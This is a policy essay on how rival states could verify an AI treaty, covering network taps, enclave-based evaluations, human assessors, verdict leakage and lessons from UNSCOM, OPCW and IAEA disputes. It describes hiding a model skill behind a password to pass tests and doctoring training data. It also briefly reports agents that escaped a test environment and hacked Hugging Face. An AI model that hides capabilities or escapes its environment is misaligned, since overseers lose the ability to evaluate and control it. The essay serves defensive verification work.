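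The two states could also divide the installation work. The verifying state would supply more taps than the site needed, and the inspected state would dismantle some at random. The inspected state's technicians would then connect the rest while the verifying state's inspectors watched every cable, so no foreigner would have to touch the network. UNSCOM, by contrast, let technicians from one government install and maintain its video system without any independent check on their work.

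These inspectors would not need to read code or see a model, so they could tell a rival far less than a human assessor could. If an inspector were dishonest, the most likely harm would be a missing tap, which a second team could find on a later visit.

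## Letting human auditors examine secret AI models

Network taps and sealed computers can do much of the checking, but they will sometimes raise a doubt that software can't settle. A person then has to examine the code, the data or the model's behaviour and decide whether the inspected state is cheating. The main difficulty is that nobody can wipe an assessor's memory afterwards, so Harack and colleagues propose limiting where assessors work, what they see and send out, and what they do next.

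### What automated tests can settle

The two states would want to try software first. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything inside it. Each side first checks a signed hash of the enclave's software to confirm that it is the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

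Trask and colleagues tried this on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, using private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI tests. They ran a second trial with Singapore's AI safety institute. The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against a user. Google owned both the model and the cloud in these trials, so the testers relied on the chip manufacturers not to work with Google against them.

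China would have more to worry about, because American companies design the leading chips of this kind and the US government could press them for help. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Even a perfect enclave only keeps the model and the questions secret. The model may still have abilities that the questions failed to bring out.

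### The doubts that need a person

Harack and colleagues describe a form of cheating that could defeat such tests. Suppose state A trains a model so that a forbidden skill, such as planning cyberattacks, appears only when the user types a password. State B's questions don't include the password, so the model passes. A long password would be practically impossible to guess. Twelve lower-case letters can form about 95 million billion passwords, and trying them all at a million per second would take some 3,000 years.

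Software might still detect something odd in A's training code, such as a routine that treats a few examples differently from the rest. A could say, perhaps truthfully, that the routine is a valuable trade secret. An expert who read the few hundred lines involved would have a better chance than the software of finding out whether that was true.

Reading the code may not be enough. Harack and colleagues don't know whether A could hide a skill without changing its code, by altering only the training data, where no reader would find a few doctored examples among billions of pages. They suspect that even skilled people with full access might miss this unless they could also use A's code to train other models on known data. If those models were much more capable than A's declared model, A would probably be hiding something. Assessors would therefore need time and chips as well as the code.

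Access to a model's internal calculations can also help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained automated auditors on three tasks. In one, the auditors had to spot when a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input, and internal access was decisive. In another, they tested whether models treated two groups equally, and extra questions and computing power mattered more. A could therefore offer B more questions instead of internal access in some inspections, but this would be a bad trade for B if B suspected deception. The models in both tasks were tiny compared with those that states would want to inspect, so the findings may not apply to larger ones.

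AI systems could take over some of the reading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes 28 mechanisms, including an AI reviewer that reads all of a laboratory's code and reports only what bears on compliance. The inspectorate would have to make sure that the reviewer saw everything, had not been tricked and was not sabotaging the review. Until both states trust such a system, human assessors will still have to look into some doubts.

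### The neutral data centre

The assessor would work in a neutral data centre run by a third country or an international institution. Both states would check its hardware, staff and physical security, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. This would stop the assessor from leaving with the model weights on a drive. It would also stop the inspected state from altering the evidence during the examination.

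A could also show inspectors one model and run another at home, in which case even an honest assessor would evaluate the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models. Hashes from network taps would help, because the centre could use them to check that A's files match what its chips had processed.

The main drawback for A is that it must send its most valuable files abroad, where the host country could seize the building or somebody could attack it. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the centre without asking the other. That would protect the weights, but A could also use this right to destroy evidence just before an assessor reached it. The agreement should therefore treat a wipe during an examination as a refusal to be inspected, unless A can show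 there was a real emergency.

Cutting the centre off from all networks would make theft harder, but it would also prevent both governments from monitoring the building from home. Harack and colleagues leave open how to solve this. They think construction could start immediately, although the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They cite RAND researchers who found in 2024 that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable institutions.

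Cankaya's facility for checking network traffic would be in the inspected state, so the weights would never leave the country. A rival state would find this location harder to accept if the examiner were human, because the inspected state's security services could bug the room or threaten the examiner. Holding the examination in a neutral country would protect the examiner better but put the weights at greater risk.

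### Consent to each item

Inside the centre, the assessor sees only what A has agreed to show. A might approve a training plan, 300 lines of code and a table of test scores, and refuse everything else. Harack and colleagues think people can contribute most by examining small items like these. They question whether a person examining an entire model or data set would notice anything their tools had missed. Negotiators could start from RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on workshops with AI and security experts and includes a matrix of access types and their risks.

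The right to refuse protects A from questions that have little to do with compliance. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether A's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could show B how to hide its forces from A's weapons. A series of narrower questions about A's code could also reveal how A trains its models.

A also learns something about B from each request. If B asks for one file out of 10,000, A will wonder who told B about it, and an informant may be in danger. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, because without it others can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results. B could hide the request that matters among 19 others chosen at random, but A would then have to expose 20 files instead of one.

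A could refuse the one item that would prove it was cheating. To address this, a treaty could let A refuse an item only if it offers another way to settle the same doubt. For example, the centre's computers could train small models with the disputed code on public data, and the assessor would see only the models' scores. Harack and colleagues suggest using experiments like this to estimate what secret code can do. They admit it is unclear where the bargaining over acceptable evidence would end, so the treaty would also need a deadline.

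### One-bit verdicts and what they can leak

After the examination, the assessor sends both governments a one-bit verdict on each question. Harack and colleagues don't specify how the assessor should send the verdicts, but suggest that even a flag visible from far outside the building might work.

Nobody could smuggle out a model this way. A model with a trillion parameters (also called weights) takes up about 8 trillion bits if each parameter needs one byte. At a thousand one-bit verdicts a year, sending the weights would take about 8 billion years.

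But a training method can be very short. A thousand bits hold 125 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for an invented secret such as "Sort the data by difficulty, train on the easiest tenth first, and repeat any lesson the model later forgets." If B already had a list of 1,024 plausible methods, the assessor would need only ten bits, and so ten dishonest verdicts, to tell B which one A was using.

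The assessor would have to give false verdicts to send such a message, which limits how much could get through unnoticed. Suppose A is complying on all 1,000 questions and the assessor raises only ten false alarms to avoid suspicion. The choice of which ten carries about 78 bits, or roughly ten characters, which is too little for a sentence but enough to pick seven items from B's list.

An assessor can also send a message through the timing of a verdict. If the assessor may report at any minute of the day, the choice among 1,440 minutes can convey about ten bits, ten times as much as the verdict itself. The centre should therefore collect the verdicts and release them together at a fixed hour.

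An assessor can remember far more than all of this. An expert could memorize a page of 3,000 characters, which holds 24,000 bits, 24 times as much as a thousand verdicts. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. B might not need many chips to try one out. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight advanced chips provide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so B would also gain from learning that A had made a method work at full scale.

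Such short verdicts also don't tell B the reasons for a verdict or how confident the assessor was. An assessor who is 60 percent sure sends the same bit as one who is certain. Adding a third answer, "unable to judge", would spare honest assessors from guessing and would raise the capacity of each verdict only from 1 bit to about 1.6. However, A could try to make its evidence so confusing that "unable to judge" became the usual answer.

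### Bribes, threats and false verdicts

A corrupt assessor can sell the secret, lie about compliance, or both. State A would pay for a false verdict of "compliant", while State B might pay for a false accusation or for the training method. The centre's walls and the one-bit limit do nothing to ensure that the assessor reports the truth.

Whether two assessors should have to agree on a verdict depends on what they have to read. If each has a 5 percent chance of secretly working for A, the inspected state, then relying on one assessor gives A a 5 percent chance of getting a false "compliant" verdict. Requiring two to agree lowers that chance to 0.25 percent, provided that A's success with one doesn't make success with the other more likely. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of working for B, A's rival, adding the second assessor raises the chance that at least one will pass on the secret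 from 5 to almost 10 percent. A second assessor is probably worth the risk for a table of test scores, but A might reasonably insist on only one for the code that contains its best method.

Threats are harder to prevent because they can happen far from the centre. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can privately threaten whistleblowers or their families, and that nobody else can realistically verify that it hasn't. An assessor with relatives in A or B would be just as exposed. The option of answering "unable to judge" would at least let a threatened assessor avoid lying without accusing anyone.

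The two states could approve a large pool of assessors and draw one at random on the morning of the examination. If A had bribed or threatened two people in a pool of 40, there would be a 5 percent chance that one of them was drawn. To get an even chance, A would have to corrupt 20, and somebody would probably report it. Harack and colleagues also suggest that examiners from neutral states might be able to see more than B's could. But those states may want AI secrets for themselves, and a great power may find it easier to pressure a small country.

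### Restrictions after the examination

The last step is to restrict what assessors do after they leave. In the milder version, Harack and colleagues would ban assessors for several years from working for any state or leading AI company. In the extreme version, assessors would live and work for years in places without outside connections, and the inspected state would check those places. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases, but would keep it as a last resort for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement.

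A restriction helps more when the secret loses its value quickly. If a training method loses half its value every year, an eighth of that value remains after a three-year restriction. If it loses half every two years, about a third remains.

An assessor barred from certain jobs could still explain a training method over dinner. Isolating assessors would prevent that for as long as the isolation lasted, but few qualified people would volunteer for it. It would also let the inspected state watch them for years, which could make them easier to threaten. Harack and colleagues suggest reducing the burden by letting assessors see the most sensitive material early in their service, then work on less sensitive cases while the restrictions last. That would keep them useful, but the centre would need a steady supply of new assessors for its most difficult cases.

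### Existing examinations of secret code and models

Governments and outside researchers already examine some secret code and models. Harack and colleagues mention that Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled facilities.

| Examination | What the examiners can see | Who employs them | Why the owner allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's UK centre | Source code and equipment for British networks | Huawei | To sell equipment in Britain |
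| Microsoft's centres | Source code of Microsoft products | Visiting governments | To sell software to governments |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, mainly through their answers to tests | The British government | Voluntary agreement |
| European Commission | Models sold in the EU, through an interface or their source code | The Commission, or experts it appoints | EU law |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Evidence about one incident | Two private research organisations | OpenAI's invitation |

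Huawei's centre, which opened in 2010, faced the most suspicion. British officials worried that the Chinese company's telecoms equipment might help China spy. Huawei paid the examiners, but they held British security clearances, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw their work. This kept Huawei's code inside the company while giving Britain some control over who read it. The examiners' findings also hurt their employer. In 2018 and 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, citing serious flaws in Huawei's engineering.

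The board also reported in 2018 that the centre could not confirm that British networks were running the code it had examined. An AI assessor would face the same problem if the model it examined had been substituted for the one in use. The centre also did not keep Huawei in the British market. In 2020, after US sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, the government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

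Microsoft's programme is the best evidence that rivals can examine each other's code. China joined in 2003, and Microsoft later opened a centre in Beijing where government experts could look for hidden weaknesses in its software. But Microsoft's customers already had this software in compiled form, and the company hoped to sell more of it. A government would have much less reason to show a rival the code behind an unreleased military model.

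The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested unreleased models from American companies since 2024. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such access for outside evaluators as voluntary. Progress on protecting the secrets has been slow, even when both sides are willing to cooperate. According to Trask and colleagues, the institute and the AI company Anthropic tried an early version of the double-blind method in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of biology data, so neither side risked a valuable secret.

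Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and fine companies that refuse access. Its leverage is the European market. The Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it offers no precedent for inspecting the models that rival states would most want to see. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to give the outside evaluators they bring in "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means, and that these evaluators often get limited access and little time.

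Auditors' access can be narrow even in a company's own country, as OpenAI's terms for an investigation in 2026 show. After its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two American organisations. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance, Goyal and colleagues report. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI also asked them to look only at the events of a single week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

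The researchers still produced a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together. In a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A rival government would have little reason to accept that assurance, because the company under investigation had chosen the examiners and decided what to remove. A one-bit verdict, such as pass or fail, would be much harder to censor, but it could not have explained what the agents did.

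Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits by how much confidence they can give. The best current practice reaches only the first of their four levels. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which is roughly what B would need to know about A. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also recommend showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A company can sue an auditor in its own country for breaking such an agreement. A has no such remedy against an assessor who has gone home to B, and B's government may have asked for the secret.

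The United States and China could rehearse the procedure on a model whose weights and code are already public. One team would hide a skill behind a password and add an invented training method to the code. Assessors from the other country would try to find the hidden skill, then write down everything they could remember about the method. Both governments would learn how often the assessors were right and how much they remembered, without risking a real secret.

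## Answering charges of political bias and loss of access

A state that receives an unfavorable verdict can call it political or expel the inspectors, even if the assessor was honest and the verdict is correct. Governments have done both many times. Some charges of bias were justified and others were excuses, so the parties to an AI agreement would need a way to tell them apart. They would also need a plan for the days after inspectors lose access.

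### Pressure, misuse and evasion

Politicization takes three forms: pressure, misuse and evasion. Pressure occurs when a sponsor, meaning a government that supports an inspectorate with money, staff or intelligence, tries to change the inspectorate's findings. Misuse occurs when a sponsor uses honest findings for another end, such as justifying an attack it had already planned. Evasion occurs when a state that has broken the rules accuses the inspectorate of bias to escape the consequences.

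| | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Officials saw or edited drafts, or threatened budgets and jobs; the wording changed without new data | Independent experts reach the same result from the same data |
| Misuse | The sponsor planned its action before the report, or went beyond what the findings support | The sponsor waited for the agreed body to decide and did only what it authorised |
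| Evasion | The accuser disputes no specific fact and withholds evidence that could clear it | The accuser names an error that others can check, and offers access |

Governments often confuse the accuracy of an inspectorate's findings with its conduct and with how sponsors use its reports. The findings may still be correct if a sponsor misuses a report, and a state that is evading inspectors may still have a fair complaint about how the inspectorate behaved.

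### Butler's report of December 1998

In November 1998 Iraq avoided air strikes by promising to cooperate fully with UNSCOM. The United States and Britain then announced that they would bomb without warning if Butler reported that Iraq had broken its promise, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1998). Because an attack now depended on Butler's report, all sides had a reason to pressure him.

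Butler's report, dated 15 December (Butler 1998, in *The Iraq Crisis*), contained mixed findings. Most inspections of monitored sites had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation. Iraq had let inspectors searching for hidden weapons into five of six sites, though it had apparently cleared out two of the five beforehand. It had kept the inspectors out of the sixth, a Ba'ath party headquarters. Butler had also asked for 12 sets of documents, and Iraq had produced papers for one. He concluded that Iraq had not provided the full cooperation it had promised.

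There is some evidence of US pressure on Butler's report. Dixon, in the Australian left-wing newspaper Green Left, quotes Washington Post reports that US officials played a direct role in shaping the text, though one official said they had sought to influence it only "at the margins". China's ambassador called UNSCOM's reports "unfounded and evasive of the facts". Butler replied that his report "danced to no one's tune". But Washington probably did not choose the report's date, because Butler (1998) had told the Security Council on 24 November that he expected to report in two or three weeks.

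Annan forwarded the IAEA's report in the same letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). The agency found that Iraq had cooperated enough for inspectors to complete their planned work. Both reports could be right because the IAEA had already accounted for most of Iraq's nuclear programme and was no longer searching party offices.

The case for misuse is stronger. The bombing began on 16 December, before the Council had discussed Butler's findings. When it met that night, nine members spoke against the strikes and five in favour. Most of the targets had no direct connection with banned weapons. Butler's critics have not shown that he invented a refusal by Iraq, but Iraq's refusal to open a party office did not by itself justify four days of air strikes.

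### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW in 1997. In 2000 its members renewed his appointment by acclamation, for a term ending in May 2005. In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, 17 members voted in favour, five against and 18 abstained, which fell short of the two-thirds majority required. The United States then obtained a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

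The US government accused Bustani of managing money poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. The OPCW added that some members already had doubts about him in 2000 and renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani said the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said Washington wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. US officials denied this.

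Bustani took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal and awarded him his lost salary and 50,000 euros in moral damages. The judges held that members could not remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked, because that would expose officials to political pressure. Only grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, and only after a hearing before an independent body.

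The tribunal did not decide whether the American criticisms were true or what had motivated them. The public record therefore shows pressure on the inspectorate's head, but not an attempt to alter a particular finding. The pressure was still serious, because every later Director-General knew what had happened to the first.

### The 2003 reports on Iraq

In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and still trying to build a nuclear one. The inspectors did not support him. On 14 February Blix reported that UNMOVIC had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions, and that lorries in one of Powell's satellite photographs might have been doing routine work. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not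 authentic, and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

Both men also reported what Iraq had failed to do. In January Blix had said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and UNMOVIC later made Iraq destroy dozens of missiles that could fly further than the UN allowed. Inspectors are harder to accuse of bias when they report facts unwelcome to both sides.

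US officials tried anyway. In Blix's account, John Wolf showed him the photographs of the drone and the cluster bomb to press him to declare a violation. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". A charge of bias or incompetence can therefore come from a verifying state as well as from the state under inspection. The pressure did not change the reports, and the invasion went ahead on 20 March despite them. In 2004 an American search led by Duelfer, Butler's former deputy, concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

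### The Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018, during Syria's civil war, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged the Douma attack.

In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. A separate team then investigated who was responsible. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders, and that gas from one of them had killed 43 people (OPCW, 2023). The team reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It also followed up alternative explanations from Syria and other states, but found no concrete information to support them.

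Two inspectors disagreed with the 2019 report. Ian Henderson argued that somebody had probably placed the cylinders by hand. Brendan Whelan, the main author of an early draft, complained that the final version left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. Whelan (2026) writes that he tried for months to reach the Director-General, Fernando Arias, whose office told staff not to "engage with this person". He adds that the official who screened his letters had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the air strikes.

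The OPCW gave its side in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The fact-finding team did most of its analysis in its last seven months, after Whelan and Henderson had stopped working on the case. Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report, and Henderson had given university professors a USB drive containing highly protected documents. The investigators concluded that both men had broken confidentiality rules, but could not establish that either had sent Henderson's paper to the website that published it.

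Whelan challenged his punishment before the ILO tribunal, which awarded him 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed a fair disciplinary procedure. His supporters said the ruling vindicated him. Al-Bab, a website that has long argued against claims that the attack was staged, points out in *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) that the judges were not asked what had happened in Douma.

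The evidence of Syrian evasion is strong. Syria refused the second team access to the sites. After Assad fell in December 2024, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the victims said that his government had forced them to give investigators false testimony (AFP, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, 2024). Whelan believes that a few officials served outside powers, but he documents an organisation refusing to listen to him, not a government ordering it to change a finding. The OPCW may have treated him badly and still have been right about the helicopter.

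### The IAEA's resolution of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva (2025)). The resolution, which the IAEA published the same day, relied on Grossi's report that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, which the agency linked to a secret programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s. The Board also said it supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

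Israel attacked the next morning. Its Prime Minister said that Iran could otherwise produce a nuclear weapon "in a very short time", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. The Board had made no such finding. A few days later Grossi told CNN that the agency had no "proof of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon" (*IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025)). According to The Jerusalem Post, an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman replied that his statement came too late and that Israel had used the resolution as a pretext. Grossi maintained that military action is a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

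Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so Israel did not need the resolution to decide on war. But the timing made the attack appear to have international support that the resolution did not offer, so Iran's charge of misuse is reasonable. Its broader charge that the agency is biased looks more like evasion, because the IAEA itself had collected the uranium samples at Turquzabad and Iran had failed for years to explain them credibly.

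### Procedures that make findings harder to dismiss

Butler's report would have benefited most from a published standard. The Council had asked whether Iraq was cooperating fully without defining "fully", so critics could cite the five open sites and supporters the missing documents. Iraq and UNSCOM also disagreed about who had to prove what. In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM should either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it compliant. UNSCOM replied that the Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure (United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999)). Amorim's panel later acknowledged that some uncertainty was inevitable and that how much to accept was "a policy judgement", according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report.

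States A and B could agree on how much access is enough before either is under suspicion. Their agreement might require A to admit inspectors to any listed data centre within 24 hours and to produce 95 percent of the records they request within two days. If the inspection body's chairman then reported that A had opened five of six sites, he would have little room to slant the result, and officials would gain little by pressing him to do so.

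Another safeguard is to have inspectors measure and let someone else judge whether there was a breach. The OPCW's second Douma team had authority only to establish facts, while member states decide whether Syria broke the convention. Blix left it to the Security Council to decide whether Iraq was in "material breach". Butler would have been less exposed to charges of bias if the Council had asked him only for the facts, although the United States and Britain could still have bombed Iraq on the basis of those facts. This separation already existed in June 2025, so Iran could attack the Board's vote without disproving Grossi's measurements. For AI, an assessor sending a one-bit verdict should answer a narrow question, such as whether a piece of code treats some training examples differently, and not whether A has broken the treaty.

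Recording dissent would have changed the Douma dispute. The OPCW could have attached Henderson's and Whelan's objections to its 2019 report, noted what evidence they had not seen, and answered each point. Instead, Henderson's paper leaked in May 2019, and the OPCW published its case against the two men nine months later. Al-Bab observes that the organisation's secrecy gave activists plenty of room to speculate. The drawback of recording dissent is that a government can recruit one team member to dissent and then quote only that person. Requiring dissenters to identify the data behind each objection would make this harder, though some AI data would be too secret to publish.

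The accused state needs a right of reply before any penalty. The OPCW (2020) published Syria's written questions about the leak inquiry together with its own response, which at least let outsiders compare the two. Iraq had no comparable chance to reply in December 1998. A compulsory ten-day wait between a finding and any action against it would have given Iraq time to open the Ba'ath party office, and would have made an earlier attack an obvious breach of the procedure. Inspectors need a right of reply too. Butler was not invited when Amorim presented the Council with a report mainly about UNSCOM's work (IPS's *UN Still Divided Over Iraq* (1999)).

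Secure tenure would have helped Bustani only if it had protected him before he was dismissed. He won his case almost 15 months after his dismissal, by which time the OPCW had a new head and the United States had invaded Iraq. An AI treaty could keep the head of its inspectorate in office until an independent panel had heard the charges, perhaps within 60 days. A long, non-renewable term would also remove the head's need to please member states before a reappointment vote.

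An inspectorate head who seeks another office can also be accused of bias. Grossi was a candidate for UN Secretary-General in June 2026 when an Iranian spokesman advised him to do his duty instead of making "electoral propaganda" (Europa Press' *Irán asegura que el acceso a instalaciones nucleares para la OIEA* (2026)). The remark does not show that his findings were wrong, but five governments can veto a candidate for that post, and three of them had a direct interest in what he said about Iran. An accused state could not make this argument if the head were barred from seeking another international office while leading the inspectorate.

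In disputes about evidence, each side could choose two experts, and those four would choose a fifth as chair. For AI, Daley suggests a similar panel, trusted by both sides, that keeps its methods secret but releases its conclusions and their uncertainty. In 2019 such a panel could have read the German toxicologists' opinion alongside the evidence that Henderson and Whelan never saw. Russia might have chosen members who would never agree, so the parties would need to approve a list of possible chairs in advance and draw one by lot if the experts deadlocked.

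These procedures would not have saved the 2003 inspections in Iraq, which already followed most of them. Procedures can help outsiders see which side is right, but they can't force a powerful state to wait for the inspectors' findings.

### How quickly a response must come

If training a large AI model takes three months, a state could train 15 models one after another in the almost four years that Iraq went without inspections. The IAEA's formal procedure has also been slow. In June 2026, a year after finding Iran in breach, the IAEA's Board regretted that Iran had still not remedied the breach (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). Only in September did it vote, 23 to three with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). A state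 could complete five three-month training runs in the 15 months between the finding and the report. Russia and China can still veto any new penalty.

Delay also does more lasting damage with AI. Inspectors who return to a uranium store can weigh what is there and look for what is missing. But a state that trained a forbidden model while inspectors were away can copy it to a hidden computer and delete the original, and the data centre will look as it did before.

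The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would save time, but false alarms are a problem. If software checks 50 innocent data centres every day and wrongly flags them in 1 percent of checks, it will raise about 180 false alarms a year, and inspectors will soon stop taking its alarms seriously. A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 checks would reduce that to about two a year, but the software would probably miss smaller violations. A trigger should therefore start an inspection rather than a penalty, to avoid a repeat of 1998, when a finding of non-cooperation led straight to bombing.

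If A has already expelled the inspectors, a trigger cannot send them back. The loss of access should itself count as an alarm, and so should any camera or network tap that sends no data for more than a day. These devices could keep sending data after the inspectors leave, provided the treaty makes A responsible for keeping them running.

### Preserved records

Old records can still expose a violation years later. After Hussein Kamel defected, UNSCOM received documents and found from them that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. It had to revise some earlier conclusions that had favoured Iraq. In Syria, OPCW investigators have visited more than 20 suspect sites since March 2025, and the new authorities have given them over 50,000 pages of documents. But inspectors got these records through a defection in Iraq and the fall of the government in Syria, and an inspectorate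 can't plan on either kind of event.

For AI, if A keeps its own records and the inspectorate keeps only hashes, an expelled inspectorate could not read a missing file. The two sides could store a second copy of less sensitive records, such as chip counts and monthly power use, in a third country. A would probably refuse to send its network traffic abroad, but the treaty could instead require A to keep the traffic for the whole period of an expulsion and treat any gap as a violation when inspectors return. That would not stop A from training a model, but it would prevent A from simply going back to normal afterward.

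### Graduated responses agreed in advance

Daley calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to each other's markets. The OPCW's treatment of Syria was graduated but slow. The first attacks that its second team investigated took place in March 2017. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Note to Syrian rebels* (2024), the OPCW gave Syria 100 days to comply with its demands, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restricted its trade in certain chemicals from 2023. Syria had given up the chemicals it declared after joining the convention in 2013, but according to Al-Bab, Assad's government had stopped cooperating in any meaningful way long before it fell.

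A timetable for AI could look like this, if state A expels the inspectors and begins a forbidden 90-day training run on the same day:

| Days since the expulsion | Response | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A must give its reasons; remote devices keep reporting | 1% |
| 3 | A replacement team of other nationalities asks to enter | 3% |
| 10 | The joint panel decides whether A's reasons are valid | 11% |
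| 14 | B may withdraw A's inspectors' access and stop selling it chips | 16% |
| 30 | B may exceed its own training limit | 33% |

B would have taken every step before A was halfway through its training. The timetable works less well if A has already been training in secret. If it had trained for 60 days, A would finish on the day B was released from its limit. Inspectors would therefore have to check often enough before an expulsion to make such a head start unlikely.

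Negotiators may object that automatic penalties will deter states from joining. Suppose membership is worth 10 units a year to A, and A sees a 5 percent chance each year that a technical fault or misunderstanding will trigger a 100-unit penalty. The expected loss is 5 units, so A joins. If A puts the chance at 15 percent, the expected loss is 15 and A stays out, even though it never meant to cheat. If A could lose only 10 units from the automatic steps, and B had to reverse them once the panel cleared A, the expected loss would be 1.5 even at 15 percent. The objection is convincing against severe penalties but not against early steps that mostly restore lost information. Anything harsher should wait for the panel's decision.

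Iran's history supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that a state may accept an automatic penalty when it signs a deal and still restrict inspectors' access further when the penalty is used. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed a participant to bring back UN sanctions without risking a veto, and Iran accepted this in return for relief from the sanctions it was already under. After France, Germany and Britain used the provision in 2025, Iran disputed their right to do so. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran cancelled its agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections at the bombed sites that November, in response to a further resolution by the agency's Board.

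The timetable would also need an exception for a state whose sites another party has attacked. Gharibabadi, by then Iran's deputy foreign minister, complained in June 2026 that the country's enemies had bombed its facilities and then treated the loss of access as a grievance against Iran (AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). Under a fair rule, such an attack would count as a violation by the attacker and would pause the timetable for the victim. The pause would have to be short, perhaps 30 days, with a procedure for safe visits already written into the treaty. Otherwise a state could cite one air strike to keep inspectors out long enough to train its next model.
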